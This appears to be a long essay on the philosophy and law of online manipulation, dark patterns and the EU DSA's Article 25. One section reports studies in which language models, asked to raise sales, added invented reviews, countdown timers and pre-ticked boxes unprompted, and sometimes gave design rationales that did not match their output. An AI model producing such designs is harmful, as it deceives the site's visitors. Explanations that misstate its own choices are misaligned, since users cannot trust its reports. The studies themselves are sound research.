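The manager's instruction, "Keep whichever page sells most," selects pages regardless of how they work. She may have limits that she never thought to mention, and might have been horrified by the winning page, but the software applies her rule without those limits. A procedure can therefore select pages without regard to how customers decide, even if everyone who set it up cares about that.

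As with the copied cancellation page, the firm's position changes once it has read the complaints. It cannot keep its extra sales without the confusion, because those sales are mistaken purchases. The confusion therefore differs from the pain a dentist foresees, which the dentist could do without. Once the firm has read the complaints, it seems fair to say that it manipulates its customers, even if it says that it merely foresees their confusion.

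In a large company, however, the support staff may know about the complaints and the sales team about the revenue, without anyone putting the two together. Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt that treats online manipulation resulting from maximising engagement as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to an individual carrying out their intentions. That could describe the recipe app's first few weeks, but not a meeting at which someone reads out the refund figures and decides to keep the page.

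The software has four counts and a rule for comparing them. It does not represent the size of a phone screen or what buyers believe, so it cannot intend buyers to misunderstand the price.

### Five answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a March 2026 revision, discusses an algorithm much like this one, which tries out content, notifications and layouts and selects those that increase some targeted behaviour. The algorithm might settle on an influence that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen it. The entry lists five possible views on whether the algorithm would then be manipulating users.

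One view is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. On this view, the recipe app's page manipulates buyers from the first day. This fits the buyers' situation, since they pay €60 instead of €5 whatever anyone at the firm was thinking. But it also counts accidents as manipulation. If an update to the phone's software had enlarged all text and pushed the billing line off the screen, buyers would have made the same mistake, and hardly anyone would say that the update manipulated them. Requiring that someone or something selected the page for its effect on sales would exclude the update. That restriction seems sensible, but it means that the effect on users is no longer all that matters.

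The opposite answer is that manipulation does require intent, so the algorithm's influence is not manipulation. On this view, a page can still be harmful, and a law can still forbid it, even if it isn't manipulative. The main objection is that this view rewards firms for not checking what their software produces. A firm whose copywriter deliberately hides the billing line manipulates its customers, but a firm whose software generates the identical page does not, as long as its staff never see how the page looks on a phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people will find both answers unappealing.

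One compromise is that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Jessica Pepp and colleagues, and a similar one to Sven Nyholm, who speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Pepp and colleagues suggest that people might use the concept as if machines could manipulate, even if machines do not literally do so, and also consider revising the concept to suit its purpose. But calling the page manipulative in this looser sense does not settle whether the firm has done anything wrong, or whether a ban on manipulation covers the page. Someone would still have to show which of the reasons for objecting to human manipulation apply to software.

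Klenk's test of indifference gives a more definite answer. On this view, a technology genuinely manipulates people to the extent that it operates without any concern for how its influence works. One objection is that software has no concerns at all, so a tool that sorts hotels by price would be as indifferent as the recipe app's test. A defender has to reply that a system can embody a concern without feeling it, as the recipe app's test could have done. If the firm had surveyed buyers and counted only sales to people who knew what they had bought, confused purchases would not have counted towards the target, and the misleading page would probably not have won. But most software has no such check, including much that misleads nobody, so Klenk's test still needs to be combined with an account of which influences are harmful.

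The last answer is that an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer did not take enough care to keep it from interacting with users in manipulative ways. This puts responsibility on someone who can do something about the problem. As a definition, though, it appears circular. To judge whether the engineer took enough care, we have to know which pages he should have prevented. Presumably these are the manipulative ones, but on this definition a page is manipulative only because he was careless. The definition also implies that if he had taken every reasonable precaution and the same page had still appeared, it would not have been manipulative, even though buyers would have been just as confused.

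It is probably best to say that the recipe app manipulates people only in a loose sense, and that the firm was careless at first and began to manipulate its customers when it knowingly kept the page. This description keeps manipulation tied to somebody's aims. But buyers in the first week have the same complaint as buyers in the tenth, and a rule against manipulation protects only the later ones. Anyone who accepts this description should therefore also want a rule for pages that nobody intended to be misleading.

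### Why automated design is hard to prosecute

In *Deception by Design* (2020), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that the digital design process will produce deception unless the law checks it. Willis attributes this to constant data collection, connected interfaces, machine learning and experimentation. Firms also profit, Willis adds, from consumers' online habits and from the illusion that consumers control the interface. The article also describes a "digital deception immunity", which arises because the usual ways of proving deceptive business conduct face barriers online.

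The recipe app shows why a law that depends on intent would be especially hard to enforce. An investigator who searched the firm's emails for a plan to hide the yearly charge would find only records of two innocent changes and a table of sales. It can also be hard to establish which page a buyer saw, since testing software may show different versions to different people and replace them within days, so the page may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates a complaint.

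A firm that uses automated testing to design its pages usually has records of which versions it tried, what it measured and how many people bought. Regulators could use these records to estimate a design's effect, and perhaps to show that the firm kept the design after learning that it confused people. The records contain little evidence of what anyone wanted before the test began. So a rule based on how a page affects its users, or on what the firm did once it knew of that effect, would be much easier to enforce against automated design than a rule based on why the firm created the page.

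### Language models that add dark patterns unasked

Software that tests pages on visitors finds misleading ones by trial and error, whereas a language model can write one before the site has any visitors. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why models that write web code do this. They learn from web pages on which manipulative patterns are common, so they can reproduce a dark pattern as an ordinary convention. Many also process only text, not the rendered page, so they can miss a line in faint grey type. The code runs and passes its tests whether or not the page is misleading. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting*, which proposes an audit of such tools, describes deceptive design produced this way as "an inherited trait rather than a conscious choice".

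In an early study, *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT, then running on the long-superseded GPT-4o. Half made a product catalogue and half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then asked twice for changes that would increase sales or sign-ups, in neutral terms such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". The researchers excluded anyone who used loaded language such as "force users". Only six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The patterns included invented reviews, countdown timers and pre-ticked sign-up boxes.

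ChatGPT gave no warnings about these designs, and only four participants expressed concern about them. *Generated online stores* (heise online) describes a smaller follow-up with two other models of the time, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet also inserted invented testimonials. Gemini 1.5 Flash used dark patterns less often, but recommended some to the user, such as a pop-up for visitors who are about to leave.

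The most detailed rates come from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, who generated 1,080 components of online shops, such as search panels, shopping carts and cancellation forms. They used four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. One third of the prompts mentioned nobody's interests. Another third added nine business goals, such as maximising sales and time on the site, and the rest added seven usability rules, such as giving users clear feedback. Designers checked each component by hand and counted a dark pattern only if at least two of them agreed on it.

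When the prompts named no interests, 52.5% of the components contained at least one dark pattern. The rate rose to 68.3% with business goals and fell to 46.7% with the usability rules, though the fall from 52.5% was small enough to be due to chance. Across all the prompts, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate (46.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (60.7%). The rate varied far more between types of component than between models. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a dark pattern, as did 82% of the forms for cancelling a membership but only 6% of the search panels.

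These rates may not hold for current models, because all four models tested have since been replaced. The prompt also told the models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", and real shops are full of dark patterns, so "unasked" is not quite right. The researchers also counted dark patterns generously. The most common pattern was using colour to encourage action, such as a red button on a sales banner. A sign-up form counted if it did not explain how the shop would use the customer's data, although that explanation might appear elsewhere on a complete website. A cancellation form that offers only to "pause" the membership is much more serious than a red button, but each counts as one component with a dark pattern.

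If the models were simply copying the web, their output should contain the same mixture of dark patterns as websites made by people. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of 11,000 shopping sites. Pressure tactics such as low-stock messages made up 91% of the dark patterns on those sites but only 14% of the models'. Visual steering and hidden information made up 5.6% on the sites and 63% in the generated components. Part of this gap is probably due to different ways of counting, and part to single components having little room for customer reviews or stock warnings. Still, the comparison only weakly supports the copying explanation.

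The same study raises the question of whether the models intended anything. The researchers asked each model to explain its design, and some explanations named the mechanism, for instance that red would create urgency and boost sales. This looks more like an intention than anything in the recipe app's software. But *Design Theater* (2026) found that tools for generating interfaces give plausible rationales that may not match the interfaces they build. A model trained on many design portfolios can write "to create urgency" beneath a red button whether or not urgency influenced the choice. This is also a problem for the study's rates of dark patterns, since Chen and colleagues relied on the explanations, and not the code alone, to identify many of them.

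The effect of the prompts is better evidence because it does not depend on believing what a model writes about itself. Stating a business goal in the prompt made dark patterns more common, so stated goals do affect the designs. But this does not show that a model aims to make users err. Terms such as "conversion rate" appear mostly in marketing material, so they may just lead the model to produce the sort of page that marketers build.

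The prompt writer's intent is easier to identify. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce dark patterns with three new prompts, using two of the models and six kinds of component. The table compares the new prompts with the earlier ones on the same components.

| What the prompt added | Components with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% |
| Rules of usability | 56.9% |
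| An instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | 48.6% |
| Six rules describing what counts as deceptive | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules on human values, such as privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The differences between the five prompts were not statistically significant overall, and almost all the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the rules on human values, the number of its components containing dark patterns fell from 22 of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 17.

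A developer who tells a model to avoid manipulative patterns does not intend to manipulate anyone, yet by this count nearly half of the resulting components contained a dark pattern. The developer may not have been careless either, at least the first time. In the shoe-shop study, however, participants could often read in ChatGPT's replies what it was doing. One reply suggested a countdown timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" in order "to create a fear of missing out". Someone who reads that and publishes the page anyway can hardly claim not to have known about the manipulation.

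## Whether manipulation has necessary conditions at all

The disputes over hiddenness and intent tend to follow the same pattern. One philosopher proposes a condition, another describes an act that seems manipulative but doesn't meet it, and the first either weakens the condition or denies that the act is manipulation. Some philosophers conclude that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the ordinary concept.

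### Manipulation as a cluster of features

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of them is sufficient and no single one is necessary. Ackerman calls this "combinatorial vagueness". The word "tall" is vague because there is no sharp cut-off on the scale of height, whereas "manipulation" involves several scales, and no rule fixes which combinations are enough.

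Cohen develops the idea in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), which treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Games are the usual example of such a concept, since chess, tennis and solitaire may have no single feature that makes them all games but resemble one another in various ways. On this view, the more of the relevant features an influence has, the closer it comes to a typical case of manipulation.

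Cohen lists ten features. Four concern the influencer: the kind of intention, its intensity, whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, and whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan. Four concern the method: whether it gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, or lacks transparency. The other two are the effect on the target and how little people would expect such an influence in the situation.

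On this view, hiddenness makes a case of manipulation more typical but is not required. A child's open nagging for an ice cream has enough of the other features to count as manipulation, though it is a less typical case than Iago's manipulation of Othello. If this is right, Susser and colleagues described the typical case well, and their only mistake was to treat its features as requirements.

"Laundry list" accounts name factors such as harm and loss of autonomy, and count an influence as manipulation if it has some or all of them. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* raises a common objection to these accounts, which is that nothing holds the factors together. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, answers that people see manipulative influence as if the influencer were operating a machine, and that this perception, not a formula, determines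 which combinations of features count as manipulation.

The metaphor gives the list some unity but does not help much in disputed cases. One feature is the intention to influence someone "in a mechanifying way", which a person can apply only if they already see what is machine-like about the influence. Two people may also see the same pop-up differently. Cohen accepts some disagreement about examples as legitimate, which is reasonable in philosophy, but a firm facing a fine needs to know whose perception will decide the case.

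### How strong is the case against definitions?

Much of the argument consists of counterexamples. In one from Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives because the beggar's need contrasts sharply with the chocolates and because he wants to set an example. He acts on his own values, so the beggar has not led him astray in Noggle's (1996) sense, but Cohen still holds that the beggar manipulates him. An app that asks for a rating just after the user has won a game similarly relies on timing.

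Some readers will think that the beggar only chose a good moment. Another of Cohen's arguments depends less on how readers judge a single case. David hopes that Dina's friend will come to a party, so he tells Dina, truthfully, that she would meet useful people there. His secret motive would seem harmless if Dina had asked for his advice, but approaching her with it, knowing that she is attracted to him, looks manipulative. Gorin's definition, which Cohen is testing, does not indicate that it matters who started the conversation. People therefore seem to need some grasp of manipulation before they can apply the definition correctly.

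This is a good reason to doubt that a short definition could settle every case, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim that manipulation has no necessary conditions. For example, being a physical object is a necessary condition for being a chair, even if nobody can define "chair" precisely.

Cohen still seems to accept one necessary condition. The same chapter begins by placing manipulations among "actions aimed at influencing people" and calls this "more or less uncontroversial". In another of the examples, Daphne leads a friend through a series of sensible choices towards the one that benefits Daphne, and like the beggar, she has an aim throughout. Cohen most likely means that manipulators always aim to influence someone, while the exact content and strength of their intention can vary. If so, the cluster view counts against a hiddenness condition and Noggle's strong intent condition,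 but not against the weaker requirement that manipulators aim to influence someone.

### Noggle's Mistake Account

Noggle's *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025) defends the Mistake Account, a general definition on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery fits this definition easily, because the person tricked makes a mistake by adopting a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt.

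Pressure is harder to fit in, because people who give in to nagging may have no false beliefs at all. Noggle's solution, as Cohen sets it out, has three steps:

1. Pressure attaches a reward to doing what the manipulator wants, or a cost to refusing.
2. If the reward or cost is large enough to make giving in the target's best option, giving in is rational. The influence is then an ordinary incentive or, if the cost is severe, coercion.
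3. If it is smaller than that, a rational target would refuse. The pressure can succeed only if the target "mistakenly chooses the lesser good".

Philosophers call this kind of mistake akrasia, or weakness of will. It means choosing what is easier at the moment over what one has most reason to do. A teenager who takes a cigarette to stop his friends' taunts may know that enduring a minute of mockery would be better.

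Noggle's account does not require manipulation to be hidden. In his view, nagging and peer pressure appear manipulative even when their targets are well aware of them. Weakness of will helps explain this, since people who give in to it often know they are making a mistake as they make it.

Its position on intent is less clear. Noggle's 1996 account required an intention to lead the target astray, and a later version, which Cohen quotes, still described trickery and pressure as "attempts" to get the target to make a mistake. The 2025 formula refers only to how the influence operates. Taken literally, it would cover the invented recipe app's payment page from the first day, but also a phone update that caused the same confusion by accident. A reading closer to Noggle's earlier work would require that someone is trying to influence the target, and would use the formula to decide which attempts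 are manipulative.

The claim about weakness of will is the most contested part. Cohen's main counterexample comes from Barnhill. One parent wants to take the family camping and the other does not. While they discuss it, the first parent asks the children whether they would like to go, and they cheer. The second parent now judges, correctly, that a camping trip is better than disappointing them. The first parent seems to have manipulated the second through pressure, even though the second makes no mistake in giving in.

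Noggle could reply that the first parent changed the other's situation, not their mind. His 1996 account set such cases aside. Cohen objects that this restriction conflicts with common usage and is hard to maintain now that so much of the discussion concerns choice architecture, which works by changing the situation. More recently, Noggle has counted some nudges as trickery because they draw attention to irrelevant facts. Cohen answers that someone with a short lunch break who takes the salad at eye level isn't making a mistake either.

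A repeated consent pop-up raises the same difficulty. Suppose refusing cookies takes ten seconds and the site asks again every day, so that refusing for a year takes about an hour. A user who cares only slightly about cookies would be right to give in, so on the Mistake Account the pop-up does not manipulate that user. It manipulates only those who value their privacy more than the hour but give in out of irritation. If the site made refusing take a minute, giving in would be the right choice for more people, and the pop-up would manipulate fewer people. Noggle could say that the firm is then guilty of obstruction, a different wrong. That may be right philosophically, but a ban based on this definition would protect fewer people as the obstruction got worse.

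The debate continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and commentaries by four other authors for March 2027.

### Doing without an exact definition

Other writers think that many practical questions can be answered without deciding whether manipulation has necessary conditions. Gibert holds that people can settle important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends identifying the "specific feature(s) of the influence" that prompted the complaint, then asking whether influence with those features is a problem.

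In one of Sunstein's examples, a property company presents its flats so that tenants concentrate on the monthly rent and overlook the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs. Tenants can complain that they could not easily see what they would pay, and a legislature can require landlords to state those costs next to the rent, without anyone first having to decide whether the company manipulated its tenants.

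Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover everything people call manipulation. His 2025 book offers two quite different accounts, and the definitions in its opening chapter are meant to capture only a set of important cases. His working definition from 2016 gives the general idea. As Cohen quotes it, efforts to influence people's choices are manipulative to the extent that they fail to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation".

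The word "efforts" implies that someone is trying to influence a choice, but Sunstein does not require that they intend to impair anyone's reasoning or that the influence be hidden. The recipe app's page would probably count as manipulation, since the firm tested it to raise sales and it works on people who have not taken in the price. Most of the uncertainty comes from the word "sufficiently", which Sunstein deliberately left open. Cohen argues that we have to use prevailing norms to decide how much engagement is enough. That makes the definition harder to apply to interfaces, where norms are still forming and the firms that profit from a design help to shape them.

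Sunstein also proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. In the book, he works out what the right would mean for artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", deliberate friction that discourages people from doing something, such as cancelling a subscription.

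*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) presents two moral arguments against manipulation. The Kantian argument is that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist argument is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Neither argument depends on the influence being hidden, though hidden influence may be especially effective at displacing a choice.

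An approximate definition helps legislators most, because they can use it to decide which practices to prohibit and then describe each one exactly. It is less helpful to a judge who has to apply a general ban on interfaces that "manipulate", because the cases that reach court are often the ones the definition does not settle.

### Can a statute add its own conditions?

A legislature can give a word a meaning it lacks in everyday speech. If a traffic law provides that "vehicle" includes a ridden horse, a rider cannot escape the law by arguing that horses are not vehicles. A statute could likewise define manipulation as intended and hidden influence, even though people also apply the word to open nagging.

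Noggle asks whether political theorists should treat "manipulation" as a technical term or follow ordinary usage, and thinks that anyone who sharply separates political manipulation from the everyday kind has to justify doing so. Legislators who depart from ordinary usage need a similar justification. They could argue, for example, that users most need protection from influences they cannot see. Pointing out that scholars commonly define manipulation as hidden would not be enough if those scholars are wrong about what the word means.

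The ordinary meaning of "manipulation" would also make a poor legal definition. Noggle points out that people call it manipulation when a party redraws electoral districts to its own advantage, though this need not change any voter's mind. Cohen's examples include a whitening agent that manufacturers put in toothpaste only to make it look as though it cleans well. Cohen concludes in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is not inherently wrong, because no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. If the concept is this broad, a ban on manipulation needs a further condition to avoid covering a great deal of harmless design.

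The main problem with an unusual definition is that it undermines fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. How serious this is depends on whether the definition is narrower or wider than common usage. A narrower definition does little harm to firms, because a designer who follows the everyday meaning will at worst give up something the law allows. It is users who lose out, since someone who complains about a decline button worded to make them feel guilty may be surprised to learn that the law against manipulation does not apply, because everyone can see how the wording is meant to work.

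A wider definition makes firms more likely to break the law without realizing it. The designer who copied a cancellation page to meet a deadline could honestly conclude that he was not manipulating anyone, and so could the staff of the recipe app in its first week. A law may still cover them, but it should state plainly that purpose is irrelevant and give examples. Fair notice matters more when the penalty is a large fine than when a regulator only orders the firm to change the page.

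If the statute doesn't define manipulation, a court could weigh a list of features, as Cohen's account suggests. Courts in many countries decide whether a worker is an employee this way, using factors such as who controls the work and who supplies the tools. Such tests are workable, but their results can be hard to predict, and a firm may not learn that its design counts as manipulative until a court rules.

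Legislators who want the law to cover pages like the recipe app's from the first day could therefore require the full price to appear on the same screen as the payment button. This would be better than broadening the meaning of "manipulate", and a designer can check it on a phone in a few seconds.

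## How an interface violates autonomy

A rule about where a price must appear covers only one design, and firms can always invent another, so the DSA also contains a general clause. Article 25 bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and the general clause extends the ban to any interface that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. Brenncke reads this clause as protecting autonomy, which roughly means governing oneself, and tries to define autonomy precisely enough for a court to use. The EU's laws on dark patterns do not define it, and philosophers disagree about it, so Brenncke looks for a conception already implicit in EU consumer law.

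### Informed decisions and rational ones

EU consumer law relies largely on disclosure. For example, traders must tell consumers the total price so that they can make an informed decision. According to Brenncke, this policy assumes that consumers can notice and remember the information, understand it correctly, think about it, and base their decision on it. These assumptions yield a model of a self-determined decision in which the consumer correctly understands the information the law requires, finds reasons in it for choosing one way or the other, and is aware of those reasons.

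Hardly anyone buys a phone charger this way, and the law does not require it. The law protects people's ability to make such a decision, whether or not they use it. A shopper may skip the product details and buy the charger because a friend recommended it, or because she would rather think about something else. Brenncke treats this as an autonomous way to manage her limited attention. If the shop's page instead causes her to overlook the details, it interferes with her ability to read them, even though she reads no less than when she chose to skip them.

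An autonomous decision in this sense need not be economically rational. Rational choice theory assesses what people choose, whereas Brenncke's model concerns how they choose. Suppose a saver understands that two funds are identical except for their fees, and picks the more expensive one because she likes its logo. An economist would call this a mistake, but nobody has impaired her ability to decide. Another saver misreads a confusing page and picks the cheaper fund by luck. The page has impaired his ability to make an informed decision, even though he ended up with the better fund.

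Brenncke still uses rational choice theory as the standard against which he measures biases. But not every design that triggers a bias violates autonomy. For example, cheerful music in an advertisement does not appeal to reflection, and EU law accepts exaggerated advertising claims as a common and legitimate practice. Identifying the objectionable designs therefore requires a further test.

### Five kinds of violation

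Brenncke derives six categories of autonomy violation from practices that EU law already restricts. The categories are therefore compatible with the law, but they cannot show whether an existing restriction was a mistake. A design that falls into one of them is only a candidate for regulation, since other considerations can outweigh autonomy.

The first category is undermining mandated information. A hotel website advertises a room at $100 a night, then adds compulsory charges for cleaning and Wi-Fi just before payment. The leading explanation of why this "drip pricing" works is that guests fix on the first figure and adjust it too little. The site violates guests' autonomy if its design leads them to misunderstand or ignore the total price, which the law requires it to disclose. If the total is prominent on the last page and guests take it in, the late charges may be irritating, but they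 don't violate autonomy in this way.

The second way an interface can violate autonomy is deception, which Brenncke defines as causing people to hold false beliefs. Unlike most definitions, this one does not require intention. Suppose a double negative in a consent form leads users to agree to share their data when they think they have refused. The form violates their autonomy because they base their decision on a false belief. If users understand the sentence after reading it twice, the wording is a nuisance but does not violate their autonomy.

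Brenncke adds that correcting the belief later does not remove the violation. A guest who spends half an hour on a booking because she thinks the room costs $100 has already made one decision based on a false belief, even if the last page states the true total. This seems right for a long booking, but the violation matters much less when the total appears after two clicks.

The third category is inducing people to enter a contract without reflecting on its content. In one of Brenncke's examples, a computer game has a green button that takes players to the next level. One day an identical button makes a purchase instead, and a player presses it out of habit. If the game first showed the price and asked the player to confirm, the switch would still be a trick, but the player would have had a chance to reflect.

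Under EU law, a buyer can reclaim the cost of travel insurance added by a pre-ticked box even if she noticed the box and thought about it. Brenncke attributes this rule to lawmakers' generalisation that pre-ticked boxes bypass reflection. The generalisation is false for some buyers, but the rule means that courts don't have to find out what each buyer was thinking.

Negative friction, the fourth category, means making it unreasonably slow, laborious or emotionally taxing for people to pursue a decision or stick to it. An example is a pop-up that keeps returning until the user consents to data processing. Brenncke uses the term "nuisance" for friction that does not effectively deter anyone. The decline button that insults the user is probably a nuisance for most people, since participants in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey rated it the least influential of nine designs. Brenncke also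 excludes "positive friction", which encourages reflection. For example, a gambling site that makes users wait a day before raising their own spending limit helps them keep to a decision they made earlier.

The fifth category is presenting users with a choice in a non-neutral way, such as with a bright "Agree" button next to a grey "Reject" button. Every layout makes something more prominent, so Brenncke counts a presentation as non-neutral only if it effectively steers biased consumers towards one option. By this test, hiding the "reject all" button in Farronato and colleagues' experiment was clearly non-neutral, while greying out the alternatives was neutral, at least in ordinary browsing. Brenncke sets no threshold for small effects, such as the effect of placing "accept all" at the top.

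This test comes close to implying that steering violates autonomy whenever it works, which Brenncke denies for advertising. Presumably the two cases differ because an advertisement is a recommendation, while a consent banner is a request for the user's own decision.

### Two clicks to leave

One practice Article 25 mentions is making a subscription harder to end than to start. Read literally, this covers a service that takes one click to join and two to leave. Brenncke argues that such a service does not violate anyone's autonomy, because joining and leaving are separate decisions, often made at very different times, and each needs its own assessment. The second click deters nobody who wants to leave, and Brenncke knows of no theory of autonomy under which it would be objectionable.

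Brenncke also appeals to the wording and history of the act. The article's introductory words suggest that it does not prohibit the listed practices in all circumstances. The European Parliament originally proposed to ban cancellation procedures that were "significantly more cumbersome" than signing up, and a recital still contains that phrase. However, the final article omits "significantly", which could mean that the legislators wanted a stricter rule. The argument that joining and leaving are separate decisions is more persuasive.

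The ease of joining still matters as evidence of how easy leaving could have been. Brenncke asks whether the effort of cancelling is unreasonable compared with the effort that this hypothetical procedure would take. Some invented figures show how the comparison might work. Suppose a music service tests three cancellation procedures, each on 1,000 subscribers who have started to cancel:

| Procedure | Subscribers who finish cancelling |
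|---|---|
| One click | 990 |
| Two clicks, the second to confirm | 985 |
| Four screens, each with a bright button that keeps the subscription | 790 |

The confirmation step makes almost no difference, and it serves to catch people who pressed the button by accident. The four screens keep about 200 subscribers who would otherwise have left. If one screen offers half price, those who stay for the discount have responded to an ordinary incentive, and the service should not count them as deterred. A screen explaining that they will lose their saved playlists might also give some a good reason to stay. But if most of the 200 pressed the wrong button or gave up, and the extra screens have no other function, the effort they require is unreasonable.

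Brenncke reasons similarly about compulsory hotel charges. The hotel could always include them in the advertised price, and it is hard to see why it would add them late except to exploit guests' behaviour. The same comparison applies to Amazon Prime's former cancellation procedure, which had many pages of warnings and unclear labels.

An interface can therefore also violate autonomy even when it makes opposite choices equally difficult. If a gym requires people to fill in a ten-page form to join and another to leave, the second form may still needlessly stop members from leaving.

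### Why manipulation is not a separate violation

Brenncke's sixth category is manipulation, which is on the list because Article 25 names it. Brenncke argues that this category is superfluous for establishing that a design violates autonomy. The argument starts from Susser and colleagues' definition, on which manipulators exploit their targets' weaknesses:

1. If manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses such as biases, exploitation is a key element of it.
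2. To call something exploitation is to say that it is wrong, so there has to be a standard for when taking advantage of a bias is wrong.
3. On an autonomy theory, it is wrong when it violates the person's autonomy.
4. The first five categories already specify when a design does that.

So a court deciding whether an interface manipulates users should first look for one of the other five violations. In Brenncke's view, intention, hiddenness and the manipulator's gain then matter only for deciding whether the violation is serious enough to prohibit.

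This gives courts something definite to look for, but step 4 requires the five categories to be complete. Brenncke collected them from existing rules, so they may not be. Suppose a banking app detects that a user tends to borrow when he is upset, and shows him loan offers only at those times. The offers are accurate, the "yes" and "no" buttons are identical, and declining takes one tap. If he accepts without reflecting, the app may fall into the third category. If he reads the terms and thinks about them while in despair, it does not seem to fall into any of the five. Susser and colleagues would probably call the app manipulative, because it secretly targets a vulnerability. Brenncke would have to deny this or add a category for exploiting moments of weakness.

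### Do manipulated people still choose for themselves?

The categories also presuppose that these designs are wrong because of their effect on autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has relatively little to do with why people should not manipulate or deceive each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss argues that manipulation does not take away its targets' ability to choose, and typically relies on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation. In her view, manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and "often quite benign and even valuable", as in the early stages of a romance.

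Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out her main argument as it applies to deception:

1. People act autonomously if they make the choice that they see as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception does not prevent them from doing so.
3. Therefore deception does not undermine autonomy, and anything wrong with it must be something else.

In the invented recipe app example, a buyer who thinks she is paying for a single month sees her purchase as justified, so by the first premise she acts autonomously.

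Martin and Strudler reject that premise. In one of their examples, scientists secretly remove a man's brain, put it in a vat and give it the experiences of an ordinary life. Each morning he seems to choose pancakes for breakfast. The choice fits everything he believes, but there are no pancakes and he has no mouth. Martin and Strudler think he clearly does not choose autonomously.

A false belief does not always make a choice less autonomous. Columbus knew that he might not reach India and took a reasonable gamble, so the decision was his own. It would also have been his own if he had ignored the evidence and sailed on an astrologer's advice, because the error would have been his fault. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a factual error is, the less autonomous the choice, except to the extent that the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

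This fits Brenncke's distinction between ignoring information and being led to ignore it. A shopper who ignores a clearly displayed price is solely to blame, but the recipe app's buyer was not taking a chance. She read the page as people normally read pages on a phone.

The reply does not work for negative friction, because a subscriber who gives up on the third cancellation screen may have no false beliefs. She is also fully aware of her reason for giving up, which is that leaving takes too long. This is awkward for Brenncke too, under whose model decisions should be based on conscious reasons. Brenncke answers that the subscriber acts from a desire to avoid the effort and not on the basis of mandated information. But Brenncke also allows consumers to decide on other grounds, such as a friend's advice. A better account would be that the subscriber had already decided to leave, and the firm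 gave her a needless reason not to carry out her decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar defence, on which pressure can compromise autonomy even when it falls short of coercion. It also describes an account by Massimo Renzo, who agrees with Buss that manipulated people still exercise their ability to choose. On his account, the manipulator wrongs them by using that ability for the manipulator's own ends. This applies to a firm that keeps a confusing page because it sells more, but not to a page that confuses people by accident.

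Buss's point about benign manipulation is harder to deny, and Martin and Strudler largely accept it. They imagine making up a story to get a friend to the airport, where his wife has just landed after military service in Iraq. They argue that the deception does not violate his autonomy because it is for his sake, does not treat him as defective, and aims at a good that he shares and that depends on his not knowing. A firm that hides the way to refuse in a cookie banner may not be treating its users as defective, but it meets none of the other conditions. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in personal relationships. If so, Buss's examples from romance show little about how a firm may treat strangers.

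### Gibert's appeal to other rights

Sophie Gibert's objection applies to business as well as romance. Her "Reductive View" holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it influences someone's reasoning in a way that infringes another right, a right against interference. In the opening of her paper, which Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023) reproduces, she says that people sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but she does not consider them rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

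Gibert supports this with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but, she thinks, does nothing wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before ties so that he will pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking bad shots. If neither the saleswoman nor the player does anything wrong, impaired reasoning cannot be what makes manipulation wrong.

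Parmer replies that many such cases are controversial and some sports penalise players for comparable tactics. Where the tactics are acceptable, this may be because players give up a claim they would otherwise have, just as boxers are allowed to punch each other even though punching people is wrong by default.

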